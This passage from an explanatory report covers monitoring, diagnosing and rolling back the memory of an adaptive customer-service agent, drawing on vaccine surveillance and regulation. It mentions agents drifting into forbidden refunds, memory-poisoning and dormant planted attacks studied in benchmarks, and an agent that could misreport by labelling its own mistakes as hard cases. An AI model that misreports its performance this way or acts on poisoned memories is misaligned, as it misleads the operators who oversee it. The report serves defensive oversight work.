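*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of the Datalink's monitoring, in which five vaccines produced ten signals. The MMRV signal changed national policy, and the other nine were spurious. Each vaccine was monitored for five to seven outcomes, so there were about 25 to 35 series of results. If each series had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone would have produced one or two. Most of the nine must have had other causes, and a correct statistical threshold does not protect against those. Nearly all the causes the paper lists could also affect tests of an agent.

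| Cause of a false vaccine signal | Counterpart for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Imprecise estimate of the normal rate | A baseline from too few probes |
| Real change in how common an illness is | More difficult complaints |
| Change in how doctors code diagnoses | A new judge or log format |
| Unsuitable comparison group | A release-day copy running with different settings |
| Wrong diagnosis code | A script that counts permitted vouchers as refunds |

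Such errors can be large enough to reverse a result. In the Datalink's early trials, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although research before approval had suggested that it caused fewer. Davis attributes this to a rise in recorded seizures over the years, most likely caused by improvements in the health plans' data collection. Once the researchers controlled for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

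*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines maxSPRT with empirical calibration, which corrects for errors of this kind. Empirical calibration uses negative controls, which are outcomes the product is known not to cause. If a vaccine appears to increase the risk of ingrown toenails, something is wrong with the comparison. The shop could include probes that refund lessons should not affect, such as questions about opening hours. A rise in failures on those probes would suggest a problem with the test or the judge, or a general loss of skill.

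### Bristol, Shipman and the choice of comparison

A hospital that treats sicker patients will have more deaths even if its doctors are excellent. Risk adjustment accounts for this by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected for those patients. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a sequential test with this adjustment to records from two British scandals.

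The first set of records covered heart operations on infants under one year old at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. With reasonable limits, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. The second set covered the patients aged 65 and over of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 people. The test could have raised an alarm about him in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors the researchers compared him with. The researchers also tested the records of a team of London heart surgeons and found no significant deviation.

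The twelve-year gap in Shipman's case came from the data and the comparison, not the test. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) call the 1985 alarm only theoretical, because data on death rates among family doctors' patients had never been available. An alarm in 1985 would have come before most of the murders and 13 years before his arrest.

They also describe a pilot study of 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. The data contained little information about patients' health, and death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for age. The researchers therefore allowed for more variation than chance alone would produce (overdispersion). Even with this allowance,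 Spiegelhalter and Best regard an alarm as a reason to investigate carefully, not as proof of wrongdoing.

Estimating the expected rate also takes more than one period of data. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how English hospitals had to reduce infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, from their level in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases one year and 23 the next, and 23 became its baseline. It missed its target in each of the next three years, with 40, 41 and 38 cases, probably because the baseline count had been low by chance.

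### When an agent's tasks become harder

Risk adjustment for an agent starts with p, the chance that the release-day agent would break the policy in a given case. The shop adds up p over all cases to get the expected number of violations, E, and compares it with the observed number, O.

Suppose the release-day agent breaks the policy in 1% of complaints about lateness and 10% of disputes about missing parcels. In a normal month with 900 complaints about lateness and 100 disputes, E is 9 + 10 = 19. The shop then switches to a courier that loses more parcels, and the next month brings 600 complaints about lateness and 400 disputes, so E is 6 + 40 = 46. If the agent breaks the policy 50 times that month, its violation rate has risen from 1.9% to 5%, but O ÷ E is only 1.09. Most of the rise comes from the larger share of disputes, and the agent has hardly changed. With 92 violations, the ratio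 would be 2, and the shop would have good reason to investigate.

A sequential test can adjust each case separately. To look for a doubling of the odds of a violation, the shop adds these amounts to its sum:

- after a violation: ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))
- after a correct decision: −ln(1 + p)

A violation adds 0.68 in an easy case, where p is 1%, but only 0.36 in a difficult case, where p is 40%, because violations in difficult cases were common from the start.

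The adjustment can also hide harm that the agent causes. If the agent pays disputed claims too readily and word gets round, more people will make dishonest claims. The formula would count these as harder cases and make allowance for them, even though the agent's own behaviour had attracted them. The shop should therefore adjust only for facts that the agent could not influence, such as the courier's record, and track the number of disputes separately. It should not let the agent classify its own cases, because the agent could then look better than it was by labelling its mistakes as difficult cases.

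### Rules for products that change

Medical device regulators already have a procedure for software they expect to change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

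A plan could limit the kinds of lesson an agent saves, even though nobody can list every lesson in advance. It might let the refund agent save notes about couriers freely, require it to pass a set of probes before using any lesson about money, and forbid it from ever changing who qualifies for a refund. A plan allowing any lesson that raised customer ratings would be too broad to support an approval.

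*FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how the FDA moved from the idea of a special approval route for adaptive algorithms towards overseeing products throughout their life. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. The agency asked makers and users of AI devices what prompts them to evaluate a device more closely and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The request, which closed for comments on 1 December 2025, was for discussion only and set no threshold or testing schedule.

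European law is more specific about trends. Under Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, makers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and lead to unacceptable risks for patients. This rule addresses slow decline, in which no single incident is serious enough to report. Makers must also state in their surveillance plans how they will identify such an increase and over what period, which prevents them from choosing a convenient baseline after seeing the data.

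The EU AI Act imposes a broader duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If an agent does, the memory that changed it may belong to the customer rather than the provider. Article 72 allows customers to supply the data, so a contract could specify which test results and memory records they share.

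The Act originally required the European Commission to issue binding rules with a template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. An annotated edition of *Article 72* prints that wording beside the amended text, which requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the requirements this monitoring is meant to check also have new dates. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Providers of systems for the listed uses may therefore have only three months between the guidance and their deadline.

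The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change plans. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Here too, the provider has to know in advance what kinds of change to expect.

### A product that learns but can be copied

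The comparison with medicine is weakest where researchers combine results. Klein and colleagues could pool results from tens of thousands of doses because every child received essentially the same vaccine. Even if 1,000 shops start with identical agents, each agent saves different lessons and may become a different product. The average can then hide the few that have become much worse. If 990 agents still break the policy in 2% of cases and ten now break it in 50%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.48%.

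Pooling results over time has a similar drawback. A year of data on a vaccine gives a more precise estimate than a month of data, but an adaptive agent changes during the year, so its pooled data mixes many states of the agent, most of which no longer exist.

An agent is easier to study than a vaccine in one respect, though, because it can be copied. The same child cannot receive both MMRV and the separate injections as a first dose, so Klein and colleagues had to compare different children and adjust for age, clinic, season and year. The shop can give the same complaint to two copies of its agent that differ in only one lesson, and repeat the test as often as it likes. Differences between customers cannot explain the result, and no customer is at risk. The shop can also measure rare harms this way, since a failure as rare as the extra seizures after MMRV would appear about 43 times in 100,000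 replayed cases.

Replay works less well for what happens after the first reply. If one copy offers a refund and the other asks for a photograph of the parcel, the recorded customer's next message fits only one of the conversations. The vaccine studies, by contrast, recorded whatever happened to the children in the following weeks. To measure later effects, such as whether refunds attract more dishonest claims, the shop would have to assign real customers to the two copies at random, as clinical trials do. An employee could check each refund before the shop pays it.

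## Finding the cause and restoring an earlier memory

After an alarm, the shop should find out whether the agent's memory is the cause before restoring an earlier version. Memory is the obvious possible cause in an adaptive agent, but the model, the system prompt or the tools may have changed in the same weeks. Restoring an old memory would not undo those changes, and the shop would lose the useful lessons that the agent has saved since. To look for the cause, the shop can copy the agent and change one part of a copy at a time.

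### Is memory to blame?

Suppose the agent's failure rate on refund probes has risen from 4% to 16%, and the judge still scores old answers the same way. The easiest test is to run the same probes on a copy of the current agent without its memory. If the copy still fails about 16% of them, the cause is probably in the model, the prompt or the tools. If the rate falls to about 4%, the extra failures occur only when the agent has its memory.

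Even then, the saved lessons may not be the cause, because a new model might misread notes that the old model handled well. The shop can check this by testing the current model with a memory from before the trouble began, and the old model with the current memory. Together with the original and current agents, these tests cover all four combinations of model and memory. The table shows invented failure rates for three possible causes.

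| Combination | Memory is the cause | Model is the cause | Only the two together fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old memory | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| New model, old memory | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Old model, new memory | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| New model, new memory | 16% | 16% | 16% |

In the last column, neither change does much harm alone. If F is the failure rate, the size of the joint effect is

joint effect = F(new model, new memory) − F(new model, old memory) − F(old model, new memory) + F(old model, old memory)

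This comes to 16 − 5 − 5 + 4 = 10 percentage points in the last column and zero in the other two. With a joint effect this large, the shop could remove most of the failures by restoring either the old model or the old memory. The prompt, tools and reasoning setting must stay the same throughout, or their effects will be mixed with those of the model and the memory.

### Model changes that nobody announced

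The shop cannot run the old model if its supplier has withdrawn it, and it may not know that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looks for such changes without access to the supplier's systems. A language model computes a probability for every possible token before choosing one, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These numbers shift when the supplier alters the weights or the software that runs them, even if the reply stays the same.

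For more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where suppliers offer a model) and asked for one token in return. The numbers vary even between identical requests, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods. They flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

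No supplier confirmed any of the changes. Two of those the researchers contacted did not reply, and two said they could not share details. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new server software. In a follow-up that needed only the visible output, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts where two first tokens were almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model would affect which one it produced. They found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which showed that the supplier had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

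The shop could run the log-probability check every hour for about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, if its supplier returns log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. The check doesn't use the agent's memory, so a change in memory cannot trigger it. If the endpoint changed just before the refund failures began, the model may have caused them. But the check can detect a single step of further training, and a change that small may have no effect on refunds.

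### Overlapping causes in Claude Code

When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out the model's weights because the API was unaffected. Its engineers still needed more than a week to find the bug, which kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. The company had meant to clear that reasoning only once, to make idle sessions cheaper to resume.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. A team that starts every probe in a fresh conversation would miss a fault that appears only in resumed ones. One clue was that customers complained of reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, since it repeatedly forced the system to reprocess text that would normally have been stored.

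The bug also overlapped with the lower reasoning effort and remained for three days after Anthropic restored the higher effort. Anyone who judged that repair by whether complaints stopped could have concluded that reasoning effort had never been a cause. It is safer to test each suspected cause separately, on a copy of the agent where the others are absent.

The instruction to keep replies short went live on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing results from before and after that date would have mixed the effects of the two changes. The engineers instead tested the instruction on both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They found the same 3% drop in each, so the new model could not explain it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the prompt, and it has promised to gradually release changes that might make the product less capable.

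### Which part of the memory failed?

If the tests point to memory, the shop still has to find out what went wrong there. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduce AgingBench, a benchmark that follows agents over 50 to 200 sessions. It distinguishes four kinds of ageing:

- Compression: the agent loses details when it writes or rewrites its notes.
- Interference: the right note is still in memory, but similar notes crowd it out.
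- Revision: a fact has changed, but the agent gives an old version.
- Maintenance: an operator's intervention, such as a model swap, makes the agent lose something it knew.

Any of these could look like a change in values. If a summary drops the rule that signed-for parcels do not qualify for refunds, the agent may start refunding them even though its priorities have not changed.

To locate the fault, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent works as usual. In the second, a perfect search finds the relevant entries in the agent's own memory. In the third, the model receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, whatever the agent saved. With perfect search and with the original passages, the model also sees competing entries, so it still has to tell the current fact from an old one. The differences in accuracy give three kinds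 of error:

- search error = accuracy with perfect search − usual accuracy
- writing error = accuracy with the original passages − accuracy with perfect search
- use error = 1 − accuracy with the original passages

Suppose the shop's agent states the right refund rule in 60% of cases in normal operation, 70% with perfect search and 95% when given the original passages. Search then accounts for 10 percentage points of its errors, writing notes for 25 and using the information for 5. The shop should change how the agent writes its notes, because a better search would help much less. The researchers treat such a result as evidence of which stage is likely at fault, not as an exact measure of each stage's share of the errors.

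A better model improves only the stages it carries out. When the whole history was in the prompt, GPT-4o mini answered 8% of factual questions correctly after 50 sessions, and the much newer GPT-6 Luna answered 94%. When the agent had to search a store of past conversations, they answered 58% and 62% correctly, because neither model could use a passage the search had not found. GPT-4o mini seldom answered that it did not know, and it gave facts about the wrong person more often as similar entries built up.

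At session 30 of the maintenance test, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory and left the model that reads it unchanged. They compared each run with one without the swap. Memories that agents search hardly changed, but some that a model keeps rewriting lost a great deal. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a memory built by Haiku 4.5, and the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than without the swap. Haiku 5.5 also kept fewer facts in this memory design when it ran from the start. The averages for this pair cover only 12 simulated histories, but they show that a model upgrade can damage a memory.

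Such damage would make the test with four combinations misleading. The current memory would fail with either model, so the shop would blame the memory, even though the model swap had caused the loss. Going back to the old model would not recover the missing notes. If the shop restored the notes without changing the model that rewrites them, they could be lost again in the same way.

AgingBench tests recall of facts, not values, but its method can show the shop that a bad refund came from a lost or outdated rule. If the agent is shown the correct rule and still pays the refund, the shop should look in its memory for a lesson that encourages such refunds.

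### Finding the lesson responsible

A harmful lesson may look harmless because it is often true, such as "a refund settles complaints about lateness". In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how a memory affects what the agent does. They stop a recorded task just before the agent acts and continue it twice from the same state, once with all the retrieved memories intact and once after a language model has rewritten one of them to remove the suspect instruction but keep the harmless facts. Rewriting is a fairer test than deletion, which would also remove useful facts that the agent might do badly without.

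The researchers record whether the rewrite changes the agent's next action, prevents an attack, prevents a rule violation or lets the agent complete a task it would have failed. They repeat each comparison three times and use the majority result. Replaying a task for every memory is too slow for live use, so they trained a small model to predict these results before the agent acts.

On the AgentPoison benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, this detector found 73% of the memories that the replays had identified as causes of drift and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The best general-purpose model tested found 56%. On MPBench, a harder benchmark, the detector found 55%. Only about 4% of the memories there caused drift, so roughly four out of five flagged memories would be false positives. The shop could use such a detector to choose which memories to replay, but not to delete memories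 automatically.

Pan and colleagues also used the detector as a live defence, with another model rewriting the flagged memories. On one benchmark, this defence cut the success rate of attacks that lay dormant in memory from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised the agent's success rate at its proper tasks from 11.5% to 56.1%. However, these attacks were planted in the memory, and the study does not show how well the method finds misleading lessons that an agent has learned from ordinary customers.

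Because the replays change one memory at a time, they miss the combined effects of multiple memories. Suppose the agent has two lessons in memory, and either is enough to make it pay a forbidden refund. If a replay rewrites only one, the agent still pays the refund because of the other, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

The shop can avoid this by first removing all the lessons saved around the time of the change. If the failures stop, it puts half of the lessons back and tests again. If a single lesson among 200 is causing the failures, repeated halving finds it in at most eight rounds. If the failures return when either half is put back alone, each half contains a lesson that can cause them. If they return only when both halves are present, lessons from the two halves cause them in combination.

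### Four ways to restore a memory

Once the shop knows what is wrong, it can choose how much of the memory to change.

| Method | What the operator does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | Replaces the whole memory with an earlier checkpoint | The agent loses every useful lesson saved since |
| Removal of single items | Deletes the lessons that tests have implicated | Copies and summaries may remain |
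| Quarantine | Keeps suspect items for inspection but hides them from the agent | The agent loses any useful facts they contain |
| Read-only memory | Lets the agent read its memory but save nothing | Existing bad lessons stay in use, and facts go out of date |

These methods work well together. The shop can make the memory read-only as soon as it starts to investigate, so that new lessons don't complicate the tests, and then quarantine the suspect items. Chen and colleagues advise operators to quarantine an item and record what the agent derived from it before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to trace the damage.

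A milder measure is to let the agent keep a lesson but limit which actions the lesson can authorise. Chen and colleagues tested this idea with a system that labelled each stored memory with its authority. In 350 pairs of cases, the labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. In the shop, a lesson about unhappy customers could then shape the wording of a reply but not trigger a payment.

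Removing items from memory can't fix drift caused by something the agent lost. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, argues that agents which select memories by task performance gradually forget those that matter for safety. If the shop's agent discarded a useful note about fraudulent claims, the shop has to copy that note from an old checkpoint into the current memory.

### Choosing the checkpoint

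The shop should restore a checkpoint saved before the change began, which may be days before the alarm. In the earlier week of invented results, the alarm came on day 6, but the CUSUM estimate for the start of the change was day 3, so the checkpoint from the evening of day 5 would probably contain the lesson that caused the trouble. Because the estimate is uncertain, the shop should choose a checkpoint from before the earliest plausible start date.

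The agent may also have saved the lesson long before the failures began. The dormant attacks that Pan and colleagues tested do nothing until a particular subject comes up. Similarly, a lesson saved in August about Christmas deliveries might not affect any customer until December. The shop should test a checkpoint before restoring it. If it has 60 daily checkpoints, and every checkpoint after the change is bad, it can find the last good one in six tests by halving the range each time. The probes need to include cases where the lesson applies, or bad checkpoints will pass.

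A checkpoint should contain the agent's notes and everything else it has written for itself. If the shop restores the notes but leaves the skills as they are, the agent may keep a refund procedure that it based on the bad lesson. The search index and the workflow also have to come from the same date as the notes.

### Is memory easy to repair?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treated memory as an easier case than weights because an operator can delete a harmful document. Deletion is easy, and plain-text memory is much easier to inspect than weights. But memory has less of an advantage in a full rollback, since a developer who has kept earlier weights can restore those too. Its advantage depends mainly on whether an operator can remove the harmful part of a memory and keep the rest.

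Summaries make a bad memory harder to remove. If an agent merges forty refund notes into one rule, the rule remains after the bad note is deleted. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indices and copies as ways harmful content can return after an apparent clean-up. A full rollback removes the summaries written after the checkpoint, but not the copies that other agents have already saved.

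Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a method that traces the effects of a faulty memory. The agent must record which memories it used for each claim, plan, action and new memory. The method starts from a memory already known to be faulty and uses these records to find what was derived from it. It keeps any result that an unaffected source also supports, deletes the faulty memory, quarantines some of the memories derived from it, and reruns only the steps needed for a new answer.

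The researchers tested their method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. It corrected the failed answer in 85.3% of them, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also preserved every harmless memory and needed 41.8% fewer calls to a model. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

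These percentages fit 34 recurrences among the 128 cases corrected with the researchers' method and 14 among the 116 corrected with the alternative. If the researchers counted recurrence that way, 94 cases stayed corrected with their method and 102 with the alternative. An operator who checked only the first corrected answer would then have favored the method that did slightly worse in the end, although a gap of eight cases could be due to chance.

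The method would probably work less well on values. It quarantines a derived memory only if that memory still contains a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or order status. A general rule such as "when in doubt, give the customer what they want" may contain none of these, so it could stay in use after the shop deleted the refund lesson it came from. The method also needs complete records and assumes that someone has already found the faulty memory.

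Other tests found that repairs often damage useful memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) planted harmful content in agents' memories and then tested selective repair. In 30.2% of cases, the repair removed the harmful content but failed to preserve the useful memories. *memorywire* (2026) tested 30 harmful entries and found that when a harmful instruction was part of an otherwise legitimate note, the only automatic way to remove it was to destroy the note. The paper's solution is to quarantine such notes until a person has reviewed them.

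Chen and colleagues found that research concentrates on how harmful content enters a memory and takes effect. They found only sparse evidence on repairing items derived from it and on how agents behave after learning resumes. Of the 12 groups of evaluations they compared, ten directly tested whether stored content led to visible unsafe behaviour. None directly tested rollback, and only two covered it in part. They chose these studies as examples, so the counts do not measure the whole field. They note that one successful attack shows an attack is possible, whereas proving recovery requires checking every place where the harmful influence might reappear. Operators can therefore claim to have repaired only the derived items they found.

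### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the memory does not recover money the shop has paid out or recall messages it has sent. For this reason, Wang and colleagues limit their method to the agent's own records, and say that irreversible actions outside those records need some form of compensation. The shop may have to honour promises the agent should not have made.

The restored agent will also have forgotten those promises. If the agent told a customer on day 4 that a refund was on its way, the version restored from day 2 may deny this or pay the refund twice. The shop should keep a separate record of payments and commitments that the agent can read but a rollback does not change.

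That record could lead the restored agent to make forbidden refunds again, because it contains many examples of them. Menon and colleagues found that several models continued the drift of an earlier agent. The shop should mark the improper refunds as errors in its order database so that the restored agent does not take them for normal practice.

### Testing the restored agent

Before the restored agent serves customers, the shop should test a copy of it with learning switched off. The test should include new refund cases where policy conflicts with pleasing the customer, rewritten versions of the cases that went wrong, and ordinary tasks with valid claims. New cases are necessary because scores on the probes that set off the alarm may improve by chance alone. The ordinary tasks show what the agent has lost in the repair.

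If the shop still has the old model, it should run the same probes on the restored agent and on the last good version of the whole agent, and have the same judge score both. It should set the highest acceptable failure rate in advance rather than rely on finding no significant difference, because a small test would rarely detect a difference even if there were one. If the limit is 5% and the restored agent fails 7 of 350 independent probes, the shop can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3.7%, so the agent passes.

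The score that *memorywire* uses brings together the parts of a successful repair:

recovery = harmonic mean of (harmful content removed, usefulness retained) × resistance to its return

If a repair removes 90% of the harmful entries and retains 60% of the memory's usefulness, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. If resistance to the harm's return is 0.75, the score is 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54. Doing nothing and wiping the memory both score zero. With this score, unlike a weighted average, a good result in one part cannot fully hide a failure in another, but the shop should still look at the three figures separately.

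### Testing again after learning resumes

An agent can pass all of these tests and then go wrong again. If the shop restores the memory from day 2 but keeps the same customers, ratings and rule for choosing lessons, the agent may learn the same lesson again. This is a serious possibility because all seven models in Zhao and colleagues' study became less safe after learning from harmless tasks.

The shop can test for this before the agent goes back into service. It restores ten copies of the checkpoint, replays the recorded cases that followed, and lets each copy save lessons. It uses several copies because chance affects which lessons an agent saves. If most of them drift again, the cause lies in what the agent learns from or how it selects lessons, and another rollback would only delay the problem. If none of them drifts, the chance that any one copy would drift could still be as high as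 about 26%.

When the drift does return, the shop has to change the learning process and repeat the replay. It could stop using ratings from cases that involve money, require an employee to approve lessons about refunds, or make sure the memory keeps examples of correct refusals. Chen and colleagues propose a measure for the last of these:

coverage = refusals, failures and corrections that the agent keeps or consults ÷ all those it observed

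If the agent correctly refused 50 refunds but kept a record of only five, its coverage is 10%, and its memory is again filling mainly with successes. The measure is a proposal, and nobody has shown what level of coverage is safe.

The replay should include a control agent that never met the misleading refund case. After-DeleteBench, a benchmark described in the memory-security survey, uses such a control to test whether an agent reconstructs deleted information, writes it back into memory or recalls it in a later session. The shop could replay the same days without the refund case. The case is an important cause if only the copies that meet it drift. If both groups drift equally, removing the case will not help.

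Customers in recorded conversations cannot react to the restored agent's new replies, so the shop has to keep testing after it returns the agent to service. It can restart its usual schedule of probes with a new CUSUM. An employee should approve refunds until the agent has accumulated more lessons than it had when it first drifted. If the original drift began after 400 lessons, a good result after 80 is weak evidence that the repair will last.

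## How strong an alarm must be to justify a rollback

A rollback erases useful lessons from the agent's memory and takes staff time, and the alarm behind it may be false. But waiting for certainty costs money, because a faulty agent keeps paying bad refunds. The shop has to decide how probable a real change must be before it restores an earlier memory.

### Weighing harm against cost

The decision depends on five quantities:

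- p, the probability that the alarm reflects a real and harmful change
- e, the share of the harm that a rollback would remove
- h, the extra harm per day
- d, the number of days until the next decision
- c, the cost of the rollback in lost learning and disruption

If the shop does nothing, it expects to lose p × h × d before it decides again. If it rolls back, it pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × h × d, the part of the harm that the rollback leaves in place. Rolling back is cheaper when

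p × e × h × d > c, that is, when p > c ÷ (e × h × d)

Suppose the agent makes 250 refund decisions a day, and the share that break the policy seems to have risen from 2% to 10%. That would be 20 extra forbidden refunds a day, so at $20 each, h is $400. The shop's next review of the agent is in ten days. Testing and restoring the memory costs $400 in staff time, and employees will do about $1,200 of extra work while the agent relearns what it lost, so c is $1,600. If the rollback removes all the harm, the threshold is 1,600 ÷ (1 × 400 × 10) = 0.4. Here, the shop should sometimes roll back even when the alarm is probably false.

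The threshold changes a great deal with e and c. Here it is for other values, with h and d as before.

| Share of harm removed | c = $400 | c = $1,600 | c = $3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| e = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Never |
| e = 0.25 | 0.40 | Never | Never |

"Never" means that a rollback would do more harm than it prevents, even if the change were certain. An e of 0.5 is realistic if the restored agent is likely to relearn the same bad lesson after five of the ten days. The shop can therefore lower its threshold by fixing the learning process before rolling back.

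The value of d should be the number of days the harm would actually continue if no one acted now. A shop that reviews its agent daily might instead set d to 1, find that one day's harm never exceeds $400, and postpone a $1,600 rollback forever.

### How often an alarm is real

The probability p depends on how often the agent really changes and how often the detector raises a false alarm. If the detector finds every real change, then

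p = real changes per day ÷ (real changes per day + false alarms per day)

Suppose the agent goes wrong once per 100 days on average. With one false alarm per 200 days, p is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.4. With one false alarm per 20 days, p is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.17, so the shop should not roll back on the alarm alone.

Even with the better detector, p can be low if the agent rarely goes wrong. If it goes wrong only once per 1,000 days, one false alarm per 200 days again gives a p of 0.17. A new operator has little idea how often its agent goes wrong, so it should try several plausible rates and see whether the decision changes.

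The formula also overstates the detector's reliability, because a false-alarm horizon accounts only for chance, not for faults in the test itself. Of the ten vaccine signals that Yih and colleagues reviewed, only one was real. If the shop's alarms were equally reliable, p would be 0.1, and a rollback would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $400.

### When to retest first

The threshold of 0.4 applies when the shop must choose now between a rollback and ten more days of the same agent. Usually it can also retest. Suppose a retest costs $20, takes a day, detects 80% of real changes and has a 5% false positive rate. The shop rolls back if the retest is positive and otherwise leaves the agent alone. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

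| Option | p = 0.67 | p = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2,667 | $667 |
| Roll back now | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Retest, then decide | $1,647 | $487 |

For the weaker alarm, the $487 consists of $20 for the test, $67 of expected harm during the extra day, $280 for rollbacks after positive results and $120 for real changes that the retest misses. A positive result raises p from 0.17 to 0.76, and a negative one lowers it to 0.04. For the stronger alarm, a retest is slightly worse than acting at once, because the extra day of harm costs more than the information is worth.

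With these numbers, retesting is the best of the three options when p is between about 0.06 and 0.65. The option to retest therefore raises the threshold for an immediate rollback from 0.4 to about 0.65. If the shop has an employee approve refunds during the retest, the delay does less harm and the threshold rises further.

The calculation assumes that the cause of a false alarm, such as a stricter judge, will not also distort the retest. The shop should therefore use fresh probes in the retest and include the release-day agent.

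### False alarms across many agents

A company that runs many agents can get false alarms often, even if each agent's detector rarely raises one. If 1,000 agents each have one false alarm per 1,000 days, the company gets one a day on average. If it rolled back automatically each time, at $1,600 per rollback, the unnecessary rollbacks would cost $584,000 a year.

A larger fleet produces more investigations but does not change p, the probability that an alarm is real. If each agent goes wrong once per 100 days, the company gets ten real alarms a day alongside its one false alarm, and p is 0.91. If each goes wrong once per 10,000 days, there is one real alarm for every ten false ones, and p is 0.09. A longer false-alarm horizon reduces the number of investigations with little delay in detection. For a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10%, making each agent's horizon 100 times as long delays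 detection by roughly 54 probes, or less than three days at 20 probes a day. The fleet would then have one false alarm every 100 days.

Several alarms on the same day suggest a shared cause. If no agent has changed and the false alarms are independent, six or more will fall on the same day only about once in four and a half years. A company that sees twenty in one morning should check whether its supplier has updated the model or its judge has changed, rather than restore the memories of twenty agents, which would probably achieve little.

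### A ladder of responses

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), which proposes controls for AI agents in banks, argues that a single threshold merges two decisions: whether an alarm deserves a person's attention and whether to take the agent offline. A tight threshold causes many needless shutdowns, while a loose one delays the discovery of real drift. The paper's solution is to have most false alarms trigger only a minor, reversible response.

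The shop can extend this idea to five responses. The table applies the cost rule to each, again assuming $4,000 of possible harm over ten days. The shares and costs are invented.

| Response | Share of harm removed | Cost | Lowest p to beat doing nothing | Lowest p to beat the response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | None directly | $20 and a day's delay | 0.06 | – |
| Stop memory writes | 10% | $60 | 0.15 | – |
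| Quarantine suspect lessons | 50% | $600 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Roll back | 100% | $1,600 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Withdraw the agent | 100% | $3,000 | 0.75 | Never |

Stopping memory writes removes little harm because the agent still follows the lessons it already has, but it keeps the problem from growing and costs almost nothing. The last column comes from comparing each response with the next milder one. Moving up is worthwhile when the extra harm removed exceeds the extra cost:

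p × (e₂ − e₁) × h × d > c₂ − c₁

A rollback is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.4, but a quarantine is the better choice when p is between 0.34 and 0.5. The shop should still roll back when p is 0.67, but when p is 0.17 it should stop memory writes and retest.

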